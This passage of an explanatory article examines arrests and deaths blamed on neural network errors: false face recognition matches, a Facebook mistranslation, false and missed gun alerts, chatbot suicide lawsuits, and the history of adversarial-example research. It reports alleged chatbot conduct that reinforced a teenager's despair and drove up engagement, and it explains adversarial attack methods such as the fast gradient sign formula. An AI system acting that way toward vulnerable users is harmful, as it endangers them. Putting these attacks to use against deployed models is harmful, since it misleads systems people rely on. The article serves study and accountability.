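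The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told Action News Jax that "it is incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor." It said that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, and that officers had "other information", which it did not describe. But Richardson's wife said an officer told the family that the 85% score was the reason for the charges. The state attorney's office said the match and the two identifications were enough to establish probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest.

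The sheriff's office is right that these witnesses were better placed than the contractor in Detroit. But by its own account it used the software "to develop a possible suspect", so without the false match Richardson would not have been in the line-up. The second witness also adds less than one might expect. Take the invented figures from the earlier example and let two witnesses choose independently:

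- If police found the suspects through other evidence, both witnesses pick 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 guilty suspects and 80 × 0.1² = 0.8 innocent ones, so 90% of these suspects are guilty.
- If police found them through a face search, both witnesses pick the same 7.2 guilty suspects but 80 × 0.4² = 12.8 innocent ones, so only 36% are guilty.

Two honest witnesses can make the same mistake when an innocent man looks like the culprit. Under Detroit's rules, police could not have obtained the warrant with only the match and the two identifications. They would have needed another kind of evidence, and a call to Richardson's employer might have ended the investigation.

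### Software or police work?

Schwartz called face recognition "simply too dangerous for law enforcement to be using at all". Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, puts the responsibility on investigators. Asked about Robert Dillon's arrest, he said that if anyone offered a match as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. McConvey took a similar view in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (in the trade publication Biometric Update, 2026).

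Dillon's case gives both sides something to use. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer photographed the security footage on its screen with his phone, which produced dim, low-resolution pictures of a face turned partly away. The sheriff's office searched with those pictures and got Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a 93% match. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) lists what police had or could have had, according to his lawsuit:

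- The restaurant's manager recognised the man as a regular customer.
- The man was collecting an order placed in advance, so the restaurant probably had his account and payment details, which police never requested.
- Number plate cameras had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident.

Dillon also told an officer by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). Police still obtained a warrant, using the match and a restaurant employee's choice from a line-up as the evidence. In its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the ACLU describes this as letting "an error-prone artificial intelligence" system replace an investigation. These are one side's allegations, and the sheriff's office declined to comment because of the lawsuit.

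Police would have had no reason to suspect Dillon if the search had not returned him as a match, and they would not have arrested him if they had checked where he was that day. The false match and the poor investigation therefore both caused his arrest, and the same is true in the cases of Lipps and Richardson.

A search can work as designed and still return only innocent people, just as Tesla's emergency braking was working as designed when it ignored a crossing truck. Each search probably used a neural network, but accounts of these arrests rarely describe the software in enough detail to confirm it. A more accurate network with a strict threshold would have returned fewer innocent people, but no network can recover detail lost when someone photographs a screen with a phone.

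The police seem mostly to blame, since in nearly all these cases an ordinary record or a telephone call would have cleared the suspect. But detectives in at least half a dozen departments made much the same mistake, some of them under policies that forbade it. This suggests that these searches can be expected to produce convincing but wrong matches, and that telling officers to treat a match only as a lead isn't enough.

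The problem is worse when police don't run the search themselves. In a letter to the police in Montgomery County, Maryland, the ACLU (2026) explained that Kimberlee Williams was jailed over a match from someone who had answered a bank investigator's alert on Crimedex, a network for sharing crime information. Officers who receive a name this way may not know which software produced it, how good the picture was or who else was on the candidate list.

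### What lawmakers and courts have done

A 2024 Maryland law prohibits police from arresting someone based only on face recognition (Ground News, 2026). The law would stop an arrest like Osorio's, but a detective can satisfy it by adding a line-up. The ACLU has therefore asked three Maryland police departments to also ban arrests based only on a match and a person's identification of the suspect (*Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*).

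The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy for police permits only algorithms that NIST has tested. It also requires a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups, but leaves the percentage blank for each department to fill in. Such a standard could reduce false matches, but it would not help an officer judge whether a particular match is false.

Lawsuits for damages have had mixed results. In August 2025, federal judge Judith Levy called Porcha Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her claim against the Detroit officer who had prepared the warrant. Levy found that the officer had not known the face recognition result was flawed, according to SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*.

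Alain Vizcay Osorio's case in Kentucky has got further. On 30 August 2024 a man with a false Texas driving licence tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, and the cameras recorded his face clearly. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the picture through face recognition software, which linked it to a police photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. Osorio and the man in the video were both Black and had facial hair, but their head shapes, haircuts, features and complexions were different. These details come from the fullest published account of the ruling, Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*.

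Kilmer swore that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. He did not mention face recognition, though his department's policy was that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Police in Florida arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025. He was sent to Kentucky, was granted bail on 24 January, and faced an indictment until prosecutors permanently dropped the case in May.

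On 6 November 2026 the federal judge S. Chad Meredith allowed his lawsuit to proceed. The Constitution, he wrote, forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). His reasoning had three steps:

1. A warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it from a claim of false arrest. It does not if the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the court, and the warrant would have lacked probable cause without the misleading statements.
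2. Nothing in Kilmer's statement linked Osorio to the bank except the unnamed tools and the claimed likeness. With the truth about the search included, there was good reason to think that no court would have issued the warrant.
3. Qualified immunity, which shields American officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right, did not apply at this stage. No earlier case had dealt with face recognition alone, but Meredith held that any reasonable officer would have seen that the conduct was unlawful.

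He compared Kilmer's method to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions, about each person who walks past. He allowed that the software is probably more reliable than the toy, but said that trusting it without question is not very different in principle. Kilmer had cited an earlier case in which an officer did not verify information from an FBI file. Meredith replied that failing to check the FBI's work differs from doing nothing to corroborate an AI system's output.

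At this stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, may still win immunity after the court considers the evidence. The district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and it does not settle the harder case, in which an officer tells the court about the match and a witness has picked the same face from a line-up.

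## Which other arrests and deaths have been blamed on neural network errors?

Police have also acted on errors by software that translates text or detects guns in video. Survivors and bereaved families have sued over two other alleged failures: a gun detector that raised no alarm before a school shooting, and chatbots that held long conversations with people who later died by suicide. The table ranks these cases by how strongly the evidence shows that a neural network contributed to the harm.

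| Case | Was a neural network in use? | Was its output wrong? | Did the wrong output contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Arrest over a Facebook post, West Bank, 2017 | Almost certainly | Yes, and Facebook admitted it | Yes, though police could have checked it |
| 2. Gun alert at Kenwood High School, Maryland, 2025 | Very probably | Yes, there was no gun | Yes, though staff had already cancelled it |
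| 3. Suicides after conversations with chatbots | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| 4. Shooting at Antioch High School, Nashville, 2025 | Very probably | Only if a camera had the gun in view | Unknown |

The chatbot cases rank above the Nashville shooting because a neural network certainly wrote the chatbots' replies, and a court can read them. In Nashville, the network may have correctly analyzed every image it received.

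### A greeting on Facebook

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker on suspicion of incitement because of a Facebook post. The photograph showed him smiling, with a coffee and a cigarette, beside a bulldozer at the building site where he worked in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit. Facebook's software translated his Arabic caption, a morning greeting, as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Police realised their mistake while questioning him and let him go, as Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*.

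Police confirmed the mistaken arrest and the release. Most of the other details come from the newspaper Haaretz, which is the only source for the claim that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The claim is plausible, but police would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

The evidence that a neural network produced the translation is stronger. Facebook's switch to neural translation was complete by 3 August 2017, about ten weeks before the arrest, as Meyer (2017) reported in *AI Techniques Now Power All Facebook Translations*. The company's engineers wrote that the change covered all of the more than 2,000 translation directions that Facebook offered. They described a network that works in this way:

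1. It processes the words of the original sentence in order and stores the result as lists of numbers.
2. It produces the translation one word at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the original words that matter most for the next one.
3. It assigns a probability to each word it could use next. The software keeps several promising partial sentences and returns the most probable complete one that it finds.
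4. If the original contains a word outside the network's vocabulary, the software looks up that word in a bilingual list compiled from the training data.

Suppose the network gives "hurt" a probability of 0.40, "greet" 0.35 and "wake" 0.25 (these figures are invented). Unless something later in the sentence changes this ranking, the translation will contain "hurt". Unlike a police officer who runs a face search and sees a score, someone reading the translation will not see how close the choice was.

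Facebook didn't explain what had gone wrong with this caption. Readers of Language Log who knew Arabic identified the word in the photograph as a colloquial short form of "may God give them a good morning", and suggested several explanations for the error. Dropping one letter gives a word that can mean "hurt them", and changing a different letter gives "slaughter them". Some dictionaries also list a rare sense of the original verb, "to attack in the morning". One reader suspected that the greeting was more common in speech than in the formal Arabic texts used for training, which would make this a case of distribution shift. Another found that Google's translator also got the word wrong, translating it as "Become them".

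The photograph made the wrong translation more convincing to police, who took the bulldozer in it as a sign of what the man intended because attackers had used bulldozers as weapons before. But the picture also showed him smiling with a coffee, which fits a morning greeting at least as well. Facebook's engineers had listed the use of accompanying photographs as future work, so the network probably translated the caption without using the picture.

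Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager at Facebook, said that the company's "translation systems made an error" and apologised to the man and his family. In the statement, which Gizmodo printed in *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*, he added that Facebook had taken steps to address "this particular issue". Other phrases could still be mistranslated. Facebook was producing 4.5 billion translations a day, so if even one in a million was dangerously wrong, there would have been 4,500 such errors daily. The company had reported an average improvement of 11% on BLEU, which measures how closely machine translations match human ones, but this average does not distinguish a clumsy phrase from one that could get somebody arrested.

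### The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, gun detection software at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, flagged Taki Allen, 16, as possibly armed, The Baltimore Banner reported. Omnilert made the software. Allen was outside the school with friends after football practice when police pulled up and pointed guns at him. They handcuffed and searched him, and found an empty Doritos packet.

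Omnilert's software examines images from a school's existing cameras and raises an alert when it detects something like a gun. The available accounts call it AI without describing the model, but software of this kind very probably uses a neural network. People then check the image twice. Omnilert's monitoring team decided that the picture of Allen closely resembled someone holding a gun and forwarded it to the school district, whose safety staff found no weapon. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

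- At 7:04 p.m. the district received the alert.
- By 7:06 two district safety officials and a police department employee had reviewed and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The reviewers had caught the software's error 11 minutes before the principal reported the alert to the police. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, which can make users miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

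The district first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should deal directly with its security staff. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team, and its head of school safety reported no false positives. That record is weak evidence because Charles County has far fewer students, but the arrangement prevents a principal from acting on an alert that reviewers have already rejected. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reported that the Inspector General recommended that Baltimore County reconsider how many people receive alerts and train its executive staff and police twice a year.

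Police told BBC News that officers had handcuffed Allen but not arrested him, according to SigmaLive's *Armed police handcuff teen after AI gun detection error in US*. Allen said that an officer "arrested me and put me in cuffs". By the police account, the Kenwood incident does not count as a wrongful arrest, but armed police did detain a boy because of a false alert.

Omnilert and the district said that the technology had worked as intended. The company's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it, and maintained that the image would still look like a gun to most people. Allen, who had been shown the picture by police, said, "It looked like a bag of chips." But the Inspector General, quoted in The Baltimore Banner, said that the software had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet. Either way, the alert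 was a false positive, because there was no gun. The claim that the technology worked as intended makes sense only if it includes the reviewers who cancelled the alert, and armed officers were still sent to the school.

The Inspector General also found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software considers a moving object and not a person's race or sex. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. The Inspector General's reason doesn't settle the question, because face recognition software can make more errors for some groups than for others without being given a person's race, and the same could be true of a gun detector. Investigators would need to compare how often the detector raises false alerts for different groups. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called for help if the students had been white, which is a question about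 the principal's judgement rather than the network.

False alerts are hard to avoid with so many cameras. The Inspector General counted 9,500 cameras in the district. If the software examines one image a second from each camera for ten hours a day, it examines 9,500 × 36,000 = 342 million images a day. At one false alert per 100 million images, staff would still receive about three a day. In practice, they have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to police. Some of the others may have been reasonable responses to toy guns, but an alert that bypasses the reviewers will usually send police to somebody who is no threat. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incident reports, lists another false Omnilert alert at Parkville High in November 2025, after which staff reportedly moved students.

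### The missed gun in Nashville

Nashville's schools were using the same product when a 17-year-old student shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, 16, in the cafeteria of Antioch High School on 22 January 2025. The software raised no alert before the shooting. Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the attack, has sued Omnilert and System Integrations, alleging that the technology failed to detect the handgun before the first shots, NewsChannel 5 reported.

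School officials said the gunman was too far from the cameras, according to Amanda Musa of CNN. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized". The company has since blamed the district's choice of which cameras to connect to the software. It pointed out that the same camera produced an alert when police drew their guns after the shooting, WPLN reported.

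If the handgun never appeared in an image, "no gun" was the correct output, and the failure was in the camera coverage. If the gun appeared but was too small or indistinct for the software to recognise, the output was a false negative. The alert for the officers' guns shows that the software was running and could recognise a weapon from that camera, but it gives little indication of whether the student's handgun was in view, which the footage could show.

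Even a clear false negative would not show that the error contributed to the death, because an alert has to reach reviewers, then the police or the people in danger, before anyone can act. At Kenwood, the district's review alone took one to two minutes. An alert might have saved a life if the student had walked past a connected camera with the gun visible several minutes before the shooting, but even a perfect detector would probably have changed nothing if he drew the gun only a few seconds before firing.

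Omnilert could make its software miss fewer guns by lowering the score at which it raises an alert, but this would produce more false alerts like the one at Kenwood. Nashville chose to run the software on more cameras and add a second gun detection system. Extra cameras help when a gun is out of view of the existing ones, but they also give the software more chances to raise a false alert.

### Lawsuits over suicides

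Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT use a large neural network to write a reply piece by piece, based on the conversation so far. Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide. A court has to test the allegations in their complaints before they count as findings.

The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over his suicide. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that the company sold a defective product that gave harmful information and encouragement to a minor, and that it failed to warn parents of known dangers. In November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse" of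 the product and cited terms of service that prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm.

OpenAI also argued that the parents had quoted selectively from the conversations. According to the company, Raine told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun at 11 and that people close to him had ignored his requests for help. OpenAI filed the logs under seal, so outsiders could not check either side's account. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the company's response "disturbing" and said Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

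Raine's case is one of many. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a 14-year-old whose family says he became obsessed with a Character.ai chatbot modelled on a Game of Thrones character. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025. A Canadian mother sued the company there in June 2026 over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

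On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. Two, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, and do not concern a death. The third is by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Its claims include negligence, product liability and wrongful death, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

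Habib's parents say that he used ChatGPT only occasionally until January 2026, when he asked it about the ancient philosophy of Stoicism. They allege that over three months its replies moved towards nihilism and reinforced dark ideas about life and death. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later. His parents say that nobody alerted them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reported that the family also says police identified his prolonged conversations with the chatbot as a contributing factor. Such a police finding would be important evidence, but this description of it comes from one side of a lawsuit.

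### When is a chatbot's reply an error?

Facebook's translation was wrong because the man had written something else, and Omnilert's alert was wrong because Allen had no gun. A chatbot's reply often can't be checked against a fact in this way, and a harmful conversation may contain no false sentences. For example, an accurate summary of a bleak philosopher's work may help a student writing an essay but harm a boy who is thinking about suicide.

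A chatbot could also give 200 replies that each look acceptable but together deepen someone's despair. It can do harm, too, by continuing to talk when it should have urged the person to seek help. Judging such a conversation requires a specification that covers the user's age, what the user has already disclosed and what the software must do next. OpenAI's terms of service don't provide one, because they tell users what not to ask but don't specify what ChatGPT should do when someone asks anyway.

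Habib's parents allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement, and Edelson also attributed the behaviour to design when replying to OpenAI. The families therefore don't necessarily claim that the network malfunctioned, and a court could hold the company liable for a badly designed product without finding that any reply was an error.

A correct translation of the Facebook caption would have prevented the arrest, but it is much harder to know whether a different answer from ChatGPT would have prevented a suicide, which usually has several causes. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, if OpenAI describes them correctly, make it less likely that the chatbot was the only cause. It could still have contributed, since a bad reply may more easily harm someone already at risk. Habib had no known history, which removes one competing explanation but does not by itself show that the chatbot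 was responsible.

One part of the Habib case might be easier to judge. After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped allowing ChatGPT to discuss suicide with users under 18, although it later relaxed some restrictions on mental health conversations. Habib's parents say ChatGPT had information showing he was 15 when he raised the subject in March 2026. If the rule still applied and the logs show that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him anyway, its replies violated OpenAI's specification. If ChatGPT refused and told him where to get help, the parents' case would depend more on the earlier conversations and on whether OpenAI should have warned them.

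## Did these incidents start the research, or was it already under way?

Publication dates can test the claim that deaths and wrongful arrests motivated research on neural networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite eleven papers as work that these mistakes motivated: two on understanding networks, five on verifying them and four on testing them. The two on understanding networks came out before any of the four incidents, and all eleven came out before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams.

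### Identical pictures, different labels

Researchers had generally assumed that a network able to recognise a picture would also recognise an almost identical copy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this was wrong and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for them as follows:

1. They took a picture *x* that the network labelled correctly, and chose a wrong label *l*.
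2. They looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network give the label *l* to *x* + *r*, while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1.
3. An exact search was too hard, so their program minimised *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*). The loss is low when the network favours the label *l*, and the number *c* determines how much the size of the change counts.

The search succeeded for every network and picture tested. Changes too small to see made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label unrelated photographs as ostriches.

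Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. About half of the handwritten digits were still classified correctly when noise made them hard for a person to read, while adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large caused all of them to be misclassified.

Szegedy and colleagues also split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on them. They made adversarial examples against a network trained on the first half, strengthened the changes and showed the resulting images to a network trained on the second. The second network got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% of images altered with random noise of the same strength. The two networks therefore shared some weaknesses even though they had no training pictures in common.

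### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny, rare pockets scattered among ordinary pictures. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that they fill broad regions and arise because networks behave too much like simple weighted sums.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of four pixel values by a weight, adds the results and answers "dog" if the total is above zero and "cat" otherwise. The weights are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. A picture of a cat has the pixel values 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, so the total is 0.1 − 0.45 + 0.15 − 0.3 = −0.5 and the classifier answers "cat".

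An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01. To increase the total most, the attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change then adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the total. Four changes add 0.02, so the total becomes −0.48 and the answer is still "cat".

If the picture has 10,000 pixels, with weights of the same size and the same starting total of −0.5, the same changes add 10,000 × 0.005 = 50. The total becomes 49.5 and the answer is "dog", although no pixel has changed by more than before. In general, the total grows by *εmn*, where *ε* is the change to each pixel, *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of pixels. If the attacker raised and lowered pixels at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 0.005 × √10,000 = 0.5.

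A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates the change *η* to a picture with this formula:

*η* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

*θ* stands for the network's weights, *x* for the picture, *y* for its correct label and *J* for the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* has one number per pixel, which is how fast the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, as +1 or −1, and *ε* is the size of each change. In the cat example, the gradient has the same signs as the weights, so the formula gives changes of +0.01, −0.01, +0.01 and −0.01.

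The method needs only one gradient calculation per picture, so it is much faster than the earlier search. On handwritten digits with *ε* = 0.25, it made one deep network mislabel 89.4% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. An *ε* of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a larger image classifier, gave a photograph.

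Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence for their explanation, because the formula works well only if the loss changes almost linearly around the picture. As more direct evidence, they reported that a deep network and a simple linear classifier chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time when both mislabelled the same adversarial digit. They acknowledged that linear behaviour did not account for every mistake the networks shared.

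Their explanation also suggested including adversarial examples in the training, which reduced the network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or higher. Even after adversarial training, the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%.

Another explanation is that a network's ordinary errors make it vulnerable to adversaries. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a proof that, for one artificial dataset whose inputs consist of many numbers, a small rate of ordinary errors can be enough to put a typical input close to one that the network gets wrong. An adversary could reliably find errors in that dataset even when the network got fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs wrong. The proof does not cover photographs,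 but if the same were true of them, the main remedy would be to make fewer ordinary errors. Each of the two explanations may account for part of the problem.

### Failures without an attacker

Networks also fail on images affected by weather, movement or an unusual viewpoint. These failures are closer to what happened on the road, since nobody altered an image to cause any of the four incidents.

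One cause is distribution shift. A network that Sotoudeh and Thakur set out to repair labelled 96.5% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly, but only 19.5% of the same digits with artificial fog added. Fog changes many pixels by large amounts, so this failure does not depend on tiny changes that happen to match the weights. The side-on truck in Joshua Brown's crash was another case of distribution shift.

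It is hard to predict which pictures a network will mislabel. *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software* (Tian, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Columbia University, shows a bird photograph that a well-trained network labelled correctly. The network labelled it an aeroplane after a rotation of 6 degrees, a cat after 24 degrees and a dog after 9 degrees in the opposite direction. It labelled another bird photograph correctly after the same three rotations.

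Networks can also rely on misleading cues, features that accompany the right answer in training pictures without determining it. If nearly every training photograph of a boat also shows water, a network could score well by detecting water, then miss a boat on a trailer. Test photographs from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because their boats would be on water too. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object around in the background of a picture sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects, so its answers depended partly on unrelated parts of the picture.

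Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded in 2014 that a network can label test pictures correctly without having learned the concepts that make those labels right. That still seems the safest conclusion, and it applies to errors caused by fog and misleading cues as well as by deliberate attacks.

### The dates side by side

The table lists the eleven papers alongside the four incidents. It gives the first release dates for the first two papers and the publication years in Sotoudeh and Thakur's reference list for the others. One of these, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), introduced a program that proves properties of neural networks.

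| Date | Papers cited as "motivated" | Incidents cited |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues (understanding) | |
| December 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues (understanding) | |
| 2016 | Bastani and colleagues (verifying) | May: death of Joshua Brown |
| 2017 | Katz and colleagues (verifying); Pei and colleagues, DeepXplore (testing) | October: arrest over a Facebook post |
| 2018 | Gehr and colleagues, AI2 (verifying); Sun and colleagues (testing); Tian and colleagues, DeepTest (testing) | March: death of Elaine Herzberg |
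| 2019 | Anderson and colleagues (verifying); Singh and colleagues (verifying); Odena and colleagues, TensorFuzz (testing) | |
| January 2020 | | Arrest of Robert Williams |

The incidents cannot have motivated the first two papers. We can't tell from the year alone whether Bastani and colleagues wrote theirs before or after Brown's death. The other eight came out in 2017 or later, so his death could have influenced all of them, but Herzberg's death could have influenced only the later ones. Williams's arrest could not have influenced any of the eleven.

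Related research is older still. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) traces work on inputs designed to deceive machine learning systems back to 2004. Much of the early interest came from the contest between spammers and email filters. Spammers misspelled suspicious words to get past the filters, and researchers designed filters that could handle the misspellings.

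The 2021 sentence can be read more generously. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote that networks are "far from infallible", then mentioned the deaths and arrests, and then wrote that "this" had motivated the research. If "this" means the networks' fallibility in general, the claim is true of all eleven papers, and the incidents are only examples of that fallibility. Most readers will probably take "this" to mean the deaths and arrests, which come right before it.

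### The reasons researchers give

An incident can't have motivated a paper that came before it, but a paper that came after it may have had other motives. The next table therefore gives the reasons stated at the start of three of the eleven papers and of two later works that cover the field.

| Work | Accident mentioned at the start? | Reason given for the research |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | No | Networks find their own solutions, which are hard to interpret and can behave unexpectedly |
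| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | No | Nobody had explained why many different models mislabel slightly altered inputs |
| Katz and colleagues, 2017 | No | Safety-critical systems need guarantees, and small changes to inputs can cause wrong outputs |
| Huang and colleagues, 2018 | Yes, fatal crashes of self-driving cars | Networks are spreading to more uses, and the public is worried about their safety |
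| Tian, 2021 | Yes, three accidents | Better testing of networks could prevent crashes |

The work of Katz and colleagues is a good example of how the field developed without an accident to start it. They cite the discovery that slight changes to an input can mislead networks as a reason for wanting guarantees. They mention self-driving cars, but their main case is an early version of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had built 45 networks to advise an aircraft when to turn, and wanted to run them on board. Anyone planning to use networks this way would want proof that the advice was safe, even if no self-driving car had ever crashed.

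Sotoudeh and Thakur give this reason in the abstract of their paper, writing that the use of networks in safety-critical areas "such as aircraft collision avoidance" has motivated many techniques for finding unsafe behaviour. They mention the deaths and arrests only in the introduction. The abstract's explanation fits the work of Katz and colleagues much better than the introduction's does.

### Did the crashes make the field grow?

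The best evidence that the incidents influenced research is the growth of the field after 2016. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) reviewed 202 papers on verification, testing, attacks and defences, and methods for explaining networks' decisions. They wrote that public concern had risen "especially after the widely reported fatal incidents involving self-driving cars", and that research to address these concerns was very active.

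Most of the 202 papers appeared after 2017, and the survey's chart of publications ends in 2018, so these papers must date from that year. That timing would fit a response to Brown's death two years earlier. Herzberg's death in March 2018 came too late to have prompted many of them, given how long research takes to do and publish.

The timing fits other explanations equally well. Companies were using networks for more tasks, and the discoveries of 2013 and 2014 had given researchers a striking problem and an easy way to experiment with it. Survey writers may also choose mostly recent work. Isolating the effect of the crashes would require comparing this field's growth with that of neural network research as a whole. Huang and colleagues reliably describe the mood among researchers at the time, but their count doesn't show what caused the growth.

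Tian's thesis offers stronger evidence about one of the eleven papers. It includes DeepTest, which looks for errors in driving networks by altering road images, for example by adding rain or fog. Tian introduces the subject with a table of three accidents:

- A Hyundai car crashed during a competition in 2014 after its sensors failed to pick up signs, lane markings and pedestrians in rain.
- A Google self-driving car hit a bus in February 2016 because it assumed the bus would give way.
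- Brown's Tesla hit the truck in May 2016.

The Hyundai crash closely matches what DeepTest tests for, so such accidents plausibly helped to shape the research. The other two match less well. The Google car wrongly predicted a driver's behaviour, an error that testing with artificial rain would not reveal. The Tesla's braking system was designed to ignore crossing traffic, so a test would only have confirmed a known limit, although Tian repeats the company's early explanation about the bright sky and argues that good testing could have avoided such crashes.

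### Imagined attacks and real accidents

Some papers cited accidents as motivation, but many others cited attacks that had never happened. Gilmer and colleagues examined more than fifty papers on defending networks against adversarial examples. Nearly all assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. The scenarios used to justify this assumption included altered stop signs, disguised malware, glasses made to fool face recognition, doctored number plates and forged cheques.

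Gilmer and colleagues found these scenarios unconvincing. Someone who wanted self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could cover it with a bag or knock it over, which works every time and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones. In realistic attacks, the changes don't need to be invisible. For example, people who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past copyright detectors, and their viewers don't mind.

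The critics also pointed out that an attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong, since every network makes some ordinary errors. Several proposed defences increased the rate of these errors and so made this attack easier.

They tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attempts to defeat it with small changes, and found that obvious changes could still defeat it. When they drew a line across a digit at a random angle, they typically needed only six tries to make the network misread it. When they altered only the background pixels, using a method designed to cause errors, the defence failed on every digit. A person could still read the digits in both cases.

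Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, noted his disagreement in it. He argued that research on small changes is useful basic research that may later help with security. He also objected to treating the ordinary error rate as the main measure of safety, since standard test pictures don't reflect real conditions either. He thought it matters more for security whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it.

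Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, answered more fully in 2019. They conceded that the usual rules are "highly limited" and that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. They defended the research because some attackers are real, attacks reveal how badly a network can fail, and the gap between people and networks is a useful measure of progress. They added that a network that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

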